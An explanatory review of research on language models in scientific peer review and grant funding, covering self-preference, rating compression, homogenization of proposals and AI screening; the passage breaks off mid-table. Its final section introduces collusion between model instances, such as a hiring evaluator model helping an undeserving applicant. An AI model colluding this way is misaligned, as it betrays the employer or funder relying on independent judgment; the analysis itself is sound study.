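Emi found that papers with more AI text got lower average scores, and took this as evidence against the idea that models prefer their own writing. But people wrote or edited most of the reviews in those averages, so the scores can't show how AI reviewers treat AI papers.

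### The raw gap

The best test of an interaction effect is Sharma, Joachims and Dean's *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), which analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences in 2024 and 2025. The study estimated how much of each text came from a model by comparing the text's word frequencies with those of known human and AI text, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews exceeded that threshold.

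Their main analysis uses ICLR, because the other two conferences publish few rejected papers. These are the average scores for 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human paper** | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| **AI-assisted paper** | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and scored other papers 0.25 points higher. The difference between the two, 0.38 points, is the interaction effect.

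AI use and typical scores might both vary between research areas, so Sharma and colleagues used a regression to account for the area:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + area + error

P is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and 0 if not, and R is defined the same way for the review. An AI-assisted review changes the expected score of a human paper by β₂ and that of an AI-assisted paper by β₂ + β₃, so β₃ is the interaction effect. The estimate of β₃ was 0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532. Accounting for the research area made almost no difference to this estimate.

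### Two reviews of the same paper

The regression still compares different papers. If the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews happened to be better than the other AI-assisted papers, those reviews would look kinder than they were. To deal with this, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average human score from the average AI-assisted score for each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-assisted review.

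For human papers, AI-assisted reviews were 0.244 points higher, almost the same as before. For AI-assisted papers, the difference fell from 0.63 to 0.340. The interaction effect was now only 0.096 points, about a quarter of the raw gap, with a p-value of 0.058. This is weak evidence of an effect, especially because the p-value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only extra kindness towards AI-assisted papers. A two-sided test would roughly double it.

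Sharma and colleagues also repeated the regression on accepted papers only. The interaction effect fell to 0.134 and was no longer statistically significant. They found no significant effect at the other two conferences, where most of the public papers were accepted. But the interval for accepted ICLR papers runs from −0.120 to 0.387, which just includes the original estimate of 0.376. Few accepted papers were AI-assisted, so this test can't rule out an effect of the original size. It also selects papers by acceptance, which depends on the scores being studied.

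### How leniency can look like favouritism

A reviewer who is generous to all weak papers will seem to favour any group that contains many of them. Suppose that AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whoever wrote them. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, the average gain is 0.4 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 for human ones. This gives an interaction effect of 0.2 points, even though no reviewer has treated an AI-assisted paper differently from an equally weak human one.

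Sharma and colleagues found both parts of this pattern at ICLR. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. Among papers scoring 3 or below, the remaining AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4–0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. The gap mostly disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-scoring group and 2.2% of the highest.

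By a rough calculation from their figures, leniency towards weak papers could account for the whole same-paper difference of 0.096. In the same-paper comparison by quality, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the lowest group, compared with about 28% of the human papers. If AI-assisted reviews added 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, the apparent interaction effect would be about 0.11 points. Leniency alone could not produce the raw gap of 0.38, so most of that gap probably reflects other differences between the papers.

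If leniency were the whole explanation, the interaction effect should disappear among papers of similar quality. But when Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, the effect was about 0.1 for the weakest papers, about 0.5 for those in the middle (scores of 5 or 6), and about 0.2 for the best. Only the middle result was statistically significant.

This might be because a single review is an unreliable measure of quality. Some papers in the middle group are actually weak but happened to get a generous review, and more of these may be AI-assisted. Leniency would then benefit the AI-assisted papers in that group more than the human ones. In the lowest group nearly every paper is weak, so both kinds would benefit equally. That would explain why the effect is largest in the middle, but probably not why it is as large as 0.5, which is roughly the full leniency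 that the weakest papers received.

Comparing reviews of the same paper showed no significant effect in any quality group, and the difference was slightly negative for papers with a score of 6. But each of the two middle groups had only about 65 AI-assisted papers, so a real effect of a few tenths of a point could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence is against strong favouritism at ICLR, but some favouritism towards middling papers remains possible.

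### Reviews with no human judgment

The reviewers in these data could accept, change or ignore a model's suggestions. To find out what a model does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. This bunching of scores in a narrow band, called rating compression, makes it harder to tell good papers from bad. Human reviewers would have rejected many of these papers, but GPT-4o's scores put nearly all of them on the accept side.

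GPT-4o scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human papers 1.62 points higher. This interaction effect of 0.63 is not evidence of favouritism, because a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would also produce a large one. Human reviewers at ICLR scored AI-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than human papers on average, so the gap between a constant score and the human scores would be 0.97 points greater for AI-assisted papers. GPT-4o's interaction effect disappeared among accepted papers, which human reviewers scored about equally whether or not they were AI-assisted.

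GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are better at telling strong papers from weak ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three recent models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The models still used a narrower range of scores than human reviewers. Two scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as people did, but none gave higher scores to the best papers, which the conference had selected for talks.

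The average score also depends heavily on which model reviews the papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review the same 504 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.5's scores averaged 3.6 out of 10 and Qwen3 VL's averaged 8.0. At the study's acceptance threshold of 4.5, Qwen3 VL would have accepted almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, and on the study's measure its scores agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly more than human reviewers agreed with each other.

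Area chairs use models too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI use in up to 49% of the area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same review scores, those with an AI-assisted report had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The chairs were evidently not copying a model's verdict, because they accepted 46.5% of a sample of 230 papers, while GPT-4o accepted only 19% when given the same reviews. They may use models more often to write up acceptances, which require less detailed criticism.

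### A randomised trial at ICML 2026

Reviewers at ICLR chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised trial of two policies at ICML, another large machine learning conference. One policy banned AI entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper.

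The policy made almost no difference to scores. Papers that the organisers randomly moved to the strict policy averaged 3.31 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.32 for the others, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. The organisers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random. Among 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average difference in score was 0.002 points.

But many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey, 22.5% of those under the strict policy admitted using a model. Pangram's software classed 48% of sampled reviews from the randomly assigned strict group as human-written, compared with 35% from the other group, so actual AI use differed by only about 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.3 points, the groups' average scores would differ by about 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.04 points, which is within the trial's margin of error of 0.07.

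The trial is therefore good evidence that allowing limited AI use doesn't change scores much, but not that reviewers who use AI give the same scores as those who don't. Kim and colleagues didn't report separate results for AI-written papers, so the trial can't show whether AI use in reviewing affects those papers' scores differently.

### A simulation that found higher scores for AI papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference where models both write and review papers. A system built on two DeepSeek models wrote a new paper from the keywords of each of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR on ten topics. The system predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the improvement it could claim was limited to that of the matching human paper. AI reviewers then scored all the papers, read simulated author replies and revised their scores. Papers with an average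 score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

The study first appeared in October 2025, and a later version uses newer models as reviewers:

| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

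All three models scored the AI papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. The differences were small, but many papers had scores close to 6, so acceptance rates rose by 9 to 24 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then had people with graduate training in computer science compare 15 pairs of papers, with two people judging each pair without knowing who had written the papers. Of the 30 judgments, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the AI paper, and three were ties. That split could easily arise by chance. Li and colleagues had also chosen the pairs where the AI reviewers most favoured the AI paper, which are the pairs where people were most likely to disagree with them. The comparison suggests that people don't share the models' preference, but it can't show how much the two differ overall.

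At the real conference, AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers lower scores than human papers (4.78 against 5.37). Several differences between the studies could explain why the simulation found the opposite:

- **The papers.** Real authors who rely heavily on AI may be less experienced or in more of a hurry. In the simulation, every AI paper had the same topic as a human paper and could claim results about as good, although nobody had run the experiments.
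- **The amount of AI writing.** A paper in Sharma and colleagues' study counted as AI-assisted if more than 15% of its text seemed to come from a model, while a model wrote the simulated papers from start to finish.
- **The reviewers.** People chose the scores at the real conference, even if a model helped with the review. No person moderated the scores in the simulation.
- **The models.** The simulation used reviewer models from 2026, while the real reviews date from 2025 or earlier.

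The simulation also covers only the AI-reader column of the two-by-two table, so it can't measure an interaction effect. The two studies don't contradict each other, because AI reviewers may favour AI-written papers of similar apparent quality even if real AI-assisted papers are usually weaker and score lower for that reason.

### Style and subject matter

Writing style may explain part of the simulation's result. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

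Macharla Vasu and colleagues produced a confident and a tentative version of each of their 504 papers, with the same scientific content. Each of the six AI reviewers scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as it scored the tentative version higher. For 21% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the tentative one, while the reverse was true for 2.8%. How much a paper sounded like a native English speaker's writing made little difference.

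However, the tentative versions had unusually many hedging words, almost 14 per thousand compared with 1.5 in the original papers. Only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. Heavy hedging seems to lower a paper's score more than extra confidence raises it. Models often remove hedges when they rewrite text, which could give AI-written papers an advantage, but Li and colleagues did not measure hedging in the AI-written papers they studied.

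AI reviewers may also undervalue certain subjects, whoever writes about them. Li and colleagues matched papers about the failures or risks of AI systems with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This effect comes only from using AI as the reviewer, and it was at least as large as the advantage of AI-written papers in the simulation.

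### Do AI reviewers add different opinions?

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly because they notice different things. In the ICML 2026 position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue that AI reviewers reduce this variety. They turned all the ICLR 2026 reviews into embeddings and measured how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 among the fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among all the others. The difference is small, though statistically clear with so many reviews.

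The difference was much larger when Baumann and colleagues generated reviews themselves for 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when models wrote them and 0.811 when people did. The models also repeated themselves from one paper to the next. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1%. Every AI reviewer had the same instructions, which probably made their reviews more alike than they would be at a real conference. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, but the difference between human and AI reviews grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions.

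The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). The models gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. Sixty papers is a small sample, so the correlations are imprecise.

Li and colleagues found much higher correlations with human scores, between 0.40 and 0.59. Their newer models may be better reviewers, but their test was also easier because it left out borderline papers. It used only rejected papers with official scores of 1–4 and accepted papers with scores of 6–9.

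Baumann and colleagues also tested how well real reviews predicted decisions, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both a fully generated review and at least one other. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of this difference may come from averaging, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones. Area chairs also read the reviews before deciding and may have ignored those that looked machine-written. Because the test compared scores with decisions, it can't establish which scores measured quality better.

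Baumann and colleagues found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, without any new experiments. They regard this as evidence that authors can easily game AI reviewers. Another explanation is that the rewriting made the papers clearer. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human readers also tended to prefer AI-improved scientific text, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting. Baumann and colleagues reply that most of the more substantial changes were unsupported additions, such as interpretations that the results didn't justify.

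The study has no human scores for the rewritten papers, which would help settle this. It also can't show whether models favour rewriting by their own family, because only GPT models rewrote the papers. GPT reviewers raised their scores more than Claude did, but they might have raised them just as much for papers rewritten by Claude.

### The case for AI reviews

The largest real trial of AI reviews had a more encouraging result. In autumn 2025, the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked each paper in several stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper. It didn't give scores or recommend decisions.

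Authors and members of the reviewing committee returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review, and rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors, 0.61 higher for raising new points and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They were rated worse on the other three criteria, which were overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

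Answering was voluntary, so self-selection could have affected these results. The mix of respondents could have too, since committee members gave most of the responses about AI reviews and authors gave about two thirds of those about human reviews. Authors may have been harsher on human reviews because these came with a score that could get their paper rejected. But both groups preferred the AI reviews overall, and authors of both accepted and rejected papers preferred them for thoroughness.

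The AAAI result is compatible with the evidence of rating compression because the system wrote only comments, not ratings. A model can find errors well but misjudge how much they matter. In their written answers, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and significance. About 49% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

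System design also mattered. When Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, the full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same model with a single prompt. GPT-4o's compressed scores came from a much simpler set-up, so they may be weak evidence of what a carefully built system could do.

Human reviewers are also a less reliable standard than these comparisons suggest. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that their average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58. Individual reviewers agree even less. If each committee's average R came from k reviews, the correlation r between two single reviewers would be roughly

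r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With three or four reviews per paper, that is about 0.26 to 0.32. By this standard, the AI reviewers' correlation of 0.15 with human scores is low, but not extremely low, and their correlation of 0.49 with each other is unusually high.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that another committee would have rejected about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepted. They still prefer human reviewers, because people's mistakes partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, while models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

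## Homogenization: the case of grant proposals

AI reviews that resemble each other are one example of homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts, ideas or judgments across many people. Grant funding is a useful place to study it because research funders want variety. They can't know in advance which approach will succeed, so they usually back several. If applicants' models all suggest similar projects, or reviewers' models all give the same ones high scores, funders are less protected against one approach failing.

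### Wording, ideas and judgments

Suppose three laboratories ask a funder for money to fight malaria. One wants to test a vaccine, one to breed mosquitoes that can't carry the parasite, and one to redesign houses to keep mosquitoes out.

If all three ask a model to polish their proposals, each may promise a "comprehensive" approach to a "crucial" problem. Their wording is then more alike, but the funder still has three different plans to choose from. If they ask the model how to strengthen their plans, each may get the same suggestion, such as forecasting outbreaks from weather data, and all three may rebuild their projects around it, which makes their ideas more alike. If the funder's reviewers all consult the same model, their judgments may converge even when the proposals are as different as before.

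Every proposal can improve while the set as a whole gets worse. If each of the three original plans has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The forecasting project has a 25% chance, which is better than any of the original plans. But the three laboratories now depend on the same idea and will succeed or fail together, so the funder's chance of at least one success falls to 25%.

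Researchers usually measure variety with embeddings. Each text's list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and the cosine distance between two texts depends on the angle θ between their arrows:

distance = 1 − cos θ

Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. If the three original proposals point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distances between the pairs are 0.29, 0.29 and 1.00, an average of 0.53. If revision moves the outer two to 30° and 60° and leaves the middle one at 45°, the average drops to 0.07.

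In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser showed this trade-off in an experiment on short stories. Some writers could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found their stories more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were more similar to each other than stories written without AI.

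Using a different model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave many models the same open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often produced very similar answers. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called time either a river or a weaver.

### The same words in more abstracts

In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) studied 221,425 abstracts of funded projects from late 2017 to mid-2026. The funders were the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most fields of science; the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supports medical research; and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees British government research funding. Naser tracked how often the abstracts used 68 words and short phrases that language models are known to overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency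 of these terms rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length, so the change was mainly in the choice of words.

By 2026 the frequency of these words had dropped well below its peak at NSF and UKRI, though it was still rising at NIH. The drop may mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models overuse them less, or that applicants are deleting words readers now associate with AI. Naser concludes that such counts are not a stable measure of AI use. They are also poor evidence about the ideas in a proposal, since two abstracts can both contain "crucial" and describe different experiments.

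### Do AI-assisted proposals resemble earlier grants?

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) is the most thorough study of ideas in grant proposals. Rejected proposals are normally confidential, but two large American universities shared all their submissions to NSF and NIH with start dates from 2021 to 2025, about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals. The researchers also analysed the public abstracts of about 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

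To estimate AI use, they took 6,000 abstracts per agency from 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 reduced each one to bullet points and then expanded the points into a new abstract. Comparing the two versions showed which words were typical of human and AI writing. The researchers then treated each later abstract as a mixture of the two:

D(x) = (1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of a sentence x in human writing, Q(x) is its probability in AI writing, and α is the share of AI-modified sentences. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 9% of AI ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, the best estimate of α is (2 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 12.5%. The real method uses many words at once, and its estimate is the α that makes the observed text most likely.

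Estimated AI use was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no detectable AI text and the other centred on an α of about 10–15%.

For each abstract, Qian and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance to everything the same agency had funded the year before. They converted this distance into a percentile, which they call distinctiveness. A score of 90 means the abstract was more unusual than 90% of others from the same agency and year.

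The study compared each researcher's proposals with others by the same researcher, because researchers who avoid AI may also be the ones who propose unusual projects. It also accounted for the year, the field and the amount of money. An award with high AI use (at the 75th percentile) was about 5 points less distinctive than one with low use (at the 25th percentile) at NSF, and about 4 points less at NIH. Each point is equivalent to one place in a ranking of 100 awards from the most ordinary to the most unusual.

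The confidential proposals showed the same pattern, so reviewers' choices can't fully explain it. Proposals with more AI text were already more similar to past grants before reviewers saw them.

### Is it only the wording?

Models might make proposals look alike without affecting the science. Qian and colleagues tested this by measuring the distinctiveness of 2021 abstracts after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. The rewriting changed the language a lot but left most of the content unchanged. The abstracts' average distance from the previous year's grants barely changed, which suggests the drop in distinctiveness reflects what researchers proposed as well as how they wrote it.

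This is a good test, but it compared the rewritten abstracts only with grants from 2020, all written before ChatGPT. By 2024, the previous year's grants included many AI-assisted abstracts, so a new AI-assisted abstract could look closer to them partly because they shared a style. Rewriting had only a small effect, so shared style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The result also depends somewhat on how AI use is measured. When the researchers used models from other companies instead of GPT-3.5 as the example of AI writing, they found broadly similar results, except that with Google's Gemini the link to distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest GPT-3.5 is a better match because most researchers used ChatGPT in 2023. That is plausible, but it would mean the method gets worse as applicants move to newer models.

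The findings are correlations, even though the study compares researchers only with themselves. A researcher might write a bold proposal by hand and use a model for a routine follow-up to an earlier project. The AI-assisted proposal would then be less distinctive, but the model would not be the reason. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their estimates are not causal. The Times Higher Education headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), goes further than the study by making a causal claim.

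Distinctiveness measures how close a proposal is to last year's grants, so it also differs from variety within a single year. If many proposals move towards the same centre, they probably also move closer to each other. But the percentiles always average about 50, so they can't show how much the whole set has narrowed.

The researchers checked whether AI led scientists away from their own earlier work. It didn't seem to, since proposals with more AI text differed no more from the same scientist's recent proposals than those with less. So there is no sign here that AI is helping scientists branch out into unfamiliar topics, one of the benefits people hope for.

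### AI use and success

At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than the same researcher's proposals with low use. Qian and colleagues found no significant difference at NSF. The next table shows the differences associated with a one standard deviation increase in AI use among the confidential proposals. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

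| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (percentile points) | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | −4.2 (−5.3 to −3.1) |
| Chance of funding (percentage points) | +0.5 (−3.4 to +4.3) | +3.2 (+1.6 to +4.9) |

The NSF range for funding is wide because there were fewer NSF proposals, and it includes the NIH estimate of 3.2. The study therefore can't rule out an equally large advantage at NSF.

The NIH result also appears only when researchers are compared with themselves. Without that step, the link between AI use and funding was much smaller and not statistically significant. Researchers with weaker records may use AI more, which would hide an advantage in the simpler comparison. Or researchers who start using AI may improve their proposals in other ways at the same time.

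An advantage of 4 percentage points is substantial if it is real. NIH's overall success rate was about 20% in recent years and 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous biomedical researcher. Four more successes per hundred proposals would mean a fifth more grants at the 20% rate and almost a third more at the 13% rate.

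Among NIH awards that began in 2023 or 2024, high AI use was also associated with about 5% more publications, but not with significantly more papers in the top 5% or top 1% of their field by citations. At NSF, AI use had no detectable association with the number of publications or highly cited papers. These papers appeared within a year or two of the start of the grant, while output from older grants typically peaked after two to four years, so it is too early to conclude that AI-assisted projects produce less important work.

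The NIH result is a correlation between AI use in writing proposals and the decisions of reviewers who, as far as anyone knows, judged the proposals themselves. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using language models in peer review. NSF prohibits its reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved, according to the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023). Some reviewers may break these rules, as many did in the ICML trial, but the study has no data on that, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers favour AI-written proposals.

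In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that human reviewers at the NIH may prefer AI-assisted proposals because AI helps applicants fit a template those reviewers may reward: safe, practical projects that lead to several papers. The study didn't test this, or whether the less distinctive proposals were the ones that won. Abstracts with more AI text scored as harder to read on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, so easier reading is not an obvious explanation.

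### A rise in applications

Funders also have more proposals to read. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

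If both figures cover the same funders, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone. AI is a plausible cause, because it makes proposals much quicker to write. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Geraint Rees of University College London says that with the newest AI agents, "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero." As with job applications, it then becomes worth sending more proposals that are unlikely to succeed.

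But in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), Rees and RoRI's director, James Wilsdon, say nobody can yet pinpoint how much of the change is due to AI. If AI were the only cause, one might expect a bigger jump in 2023 and 2024, when researchers were already using ChatGPT. The late jump could be due to better models or something else that happened in 2025.

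DrugMonkey attributes much of the drop in NIH's success rate to a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once, which leaves less money for new grants. Researchers then resubmitted good proposals that had been rejected. At a 20% success rate, a researcher needs an average of five proposals to win one grant, and at 13% almost eight. If everyone kept applying until they had a grant, this drop would raise the number of applications by about half even without AI.

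NIH also missed many review meetings during the lapse in federal funding in late 2025. In its notice *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH reported that more than 35,000 applications were under review for a single round, with more still to come, despite a cap on how many each researcher can submit per year. The previous record was 33,640.

AI and low success rates can reinforce each other. If AI lets some researchers submit more proposals while the budget stays the same, everyone's chances fall, and the rest have to submit more as well. AI could therefore indirectly lead to more proposals written entirely by hand.

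More proposals also mean less human attention for each one. NIH now has its review panels discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half, although three reviewers still write a critique of every application.

Weak proposals have also become less common. Times Higher Education reports that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, which was released four years after the comparison starts. Rees and Wilsdon expect that if these trends continue, reviewers will face so many good proposals that their choices become largely arbitrary.

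### Models that screen proposals

One response is to use AI to remove weak proposals before full review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, does this. The foundation receives 500–700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and traditionally funds about one in twenty.

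The system uses three small language models that sort text into categories but, unlike chatbots, don't write it. The foundation trained them on earlier proposals and their review scores. If all three place a new proposal in the bottom category, two experienced reviewers briefly check it. The proposal goes on to full review if either reviewer has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it.

In 2022 the foundation tested this system alongside its normal process, with no effect on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals and the reviewers reinstated 30 of those, so the system would have rejected 86. One of the 86 won funding in the normal process. With a 5% success rate, rejecting 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four funded projects, so the system did much better than chance.

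The foundation began using the system in 2023, when it removed 63 of 493 proposals. Nobody knows how many of those deserved funding, because they never received a full review. By 2025 the models were flagging 122 of 714 applications, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

The funded project that the system would have rejected was very different from the foundation's usual winners. This weakness is predictable because the models rely on statistical similarities to past proposals. The two reviewers who checked the project agreed with the models' assessment. Knowing that the models had flagged most of the proposals they were reading may have influenced them, a risk that reviewers raised in a workshop after the trial. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that reviewers also learned at the workshop that the models might flag unusually innovative work, and that recognising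 its value was the reviewers' job.

AI-assisted writing and AI screening could reinforce each other. AI-assisted proposals tend to be closer to past grants, and a screening model trained on past grants tends to favour proposals that resemble them. Applicants who write unusual proposals without AI could then be at a disadvantage, even if the screening model can't recognise AI text. Over several years, this could also reduce the variety of past winners that both kinds of model learn from. La Caixa's trial didn't measure applicants' AI use, so this remains a hypothesis.

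### Can models score proposals like experts?

Scoring is harder than finding the weakest proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human experts on 2,267 British proposals from 2023. UKRI required the researchers to work on a secure system without internet access, so they could use only models small enough to run there. For each proposal, the researchers averaged up to ten scores, obtained by varying the instructions slightly.

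The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers' average scores and 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. The correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, so the model was only slightly worse than a typical reviewer at predicting another reviewer's scores, mainly because reviewers agree so little. If a funder used the model to choose the better of two proposals, the choice would match the reviewers' average verdict 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

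Members of the final funding panels agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.38, while the model's correlation with individual members was 0.14. Some of the panels' agreement may come from shared information, because members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. The model's input was only two sections of each proposal, without the reviewers' scores or comments.

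The models' scores were also higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. In one set of 524 proposals, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging ten scores narrows the range somewhat, but this looks like the same rating compression found in AI reviews of papers. A funder could still use the scores to rank proposals, as Thelwall and colleagues recommend, but a pass mark designed for human scores would let too many through.

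A smaller study offers some evidence on whether the judgments themselves are becoming more alike. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had several models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are available under Sweden's public records law. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other and at 0.22 with the experts' scores. The models therefore shared some preferences that the experts didn't.

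The models, however, agreed with each other far less than the human reviewers did. The best result for any model was a correlation of 0.33 with the experts. Sandström and Thelwall say this is 56% of the correlation between the reviewers, which implies that the reviewers agreed at about 0.59. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite for conference papers, where AI reviewers agreed with each other more than human reviewers usually do. The two levels of agreement in the Swedish study aren't fully comparable, because the reviewers also judged the applicants' competence and may have known their records, while the models saw only the text of the proposals.

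Gemma's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries, but Thelwall and colleagues note that this fell to 0.24 with the full proposals. The difference could be chance, since there were only 142 proposals. It may also mean that Gemma's assessments depended more on the topic than on the research plan, in which case funders that relied on the model would tend to favour topics that are already popular.

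Stronger models than these are now available, and they may agree with experts more closely. More importantly, neither study compared AI-assisted proposals with unassisted ones. The Swedish applications are older than language models, and the British ones date from the year AI writing began to spread. UKRI could make this comparison by estimating AI use in each of its more recent applications and checking whether models score the AI-assisted ones higher than its human reviewers do.

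## Correlated judgment, coordination and collusion between model instances

Models that share preferences can appear to be working together even when they aren't. For example, several models may give the same grant proposal a high score, or a model may praise a letter that another copy of it wrote. This matters to an employer or funder because keeping two instances apart can prevent coordination but doesn't change the preferences they already share.

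### Three explanations for the same result

Suppose two instances of a model both answer "Paris" when asked to name a city. Their judgments may be correlated because similar training led them to the same answer. They may also have coordinated tacitly, each acting on what it expected the other to do, without exchanging messages. Collusion is coordination between parties meant to be independent or opposed, at the expense of those they serve. A price cartel harms the firms' customers, and a hiring evaluator model that colluded to help an undeserving applicant would harm the employer.

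| | What it requires | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated judgment** | Similar training | The answers match even when neither model has a reason to consider the other |
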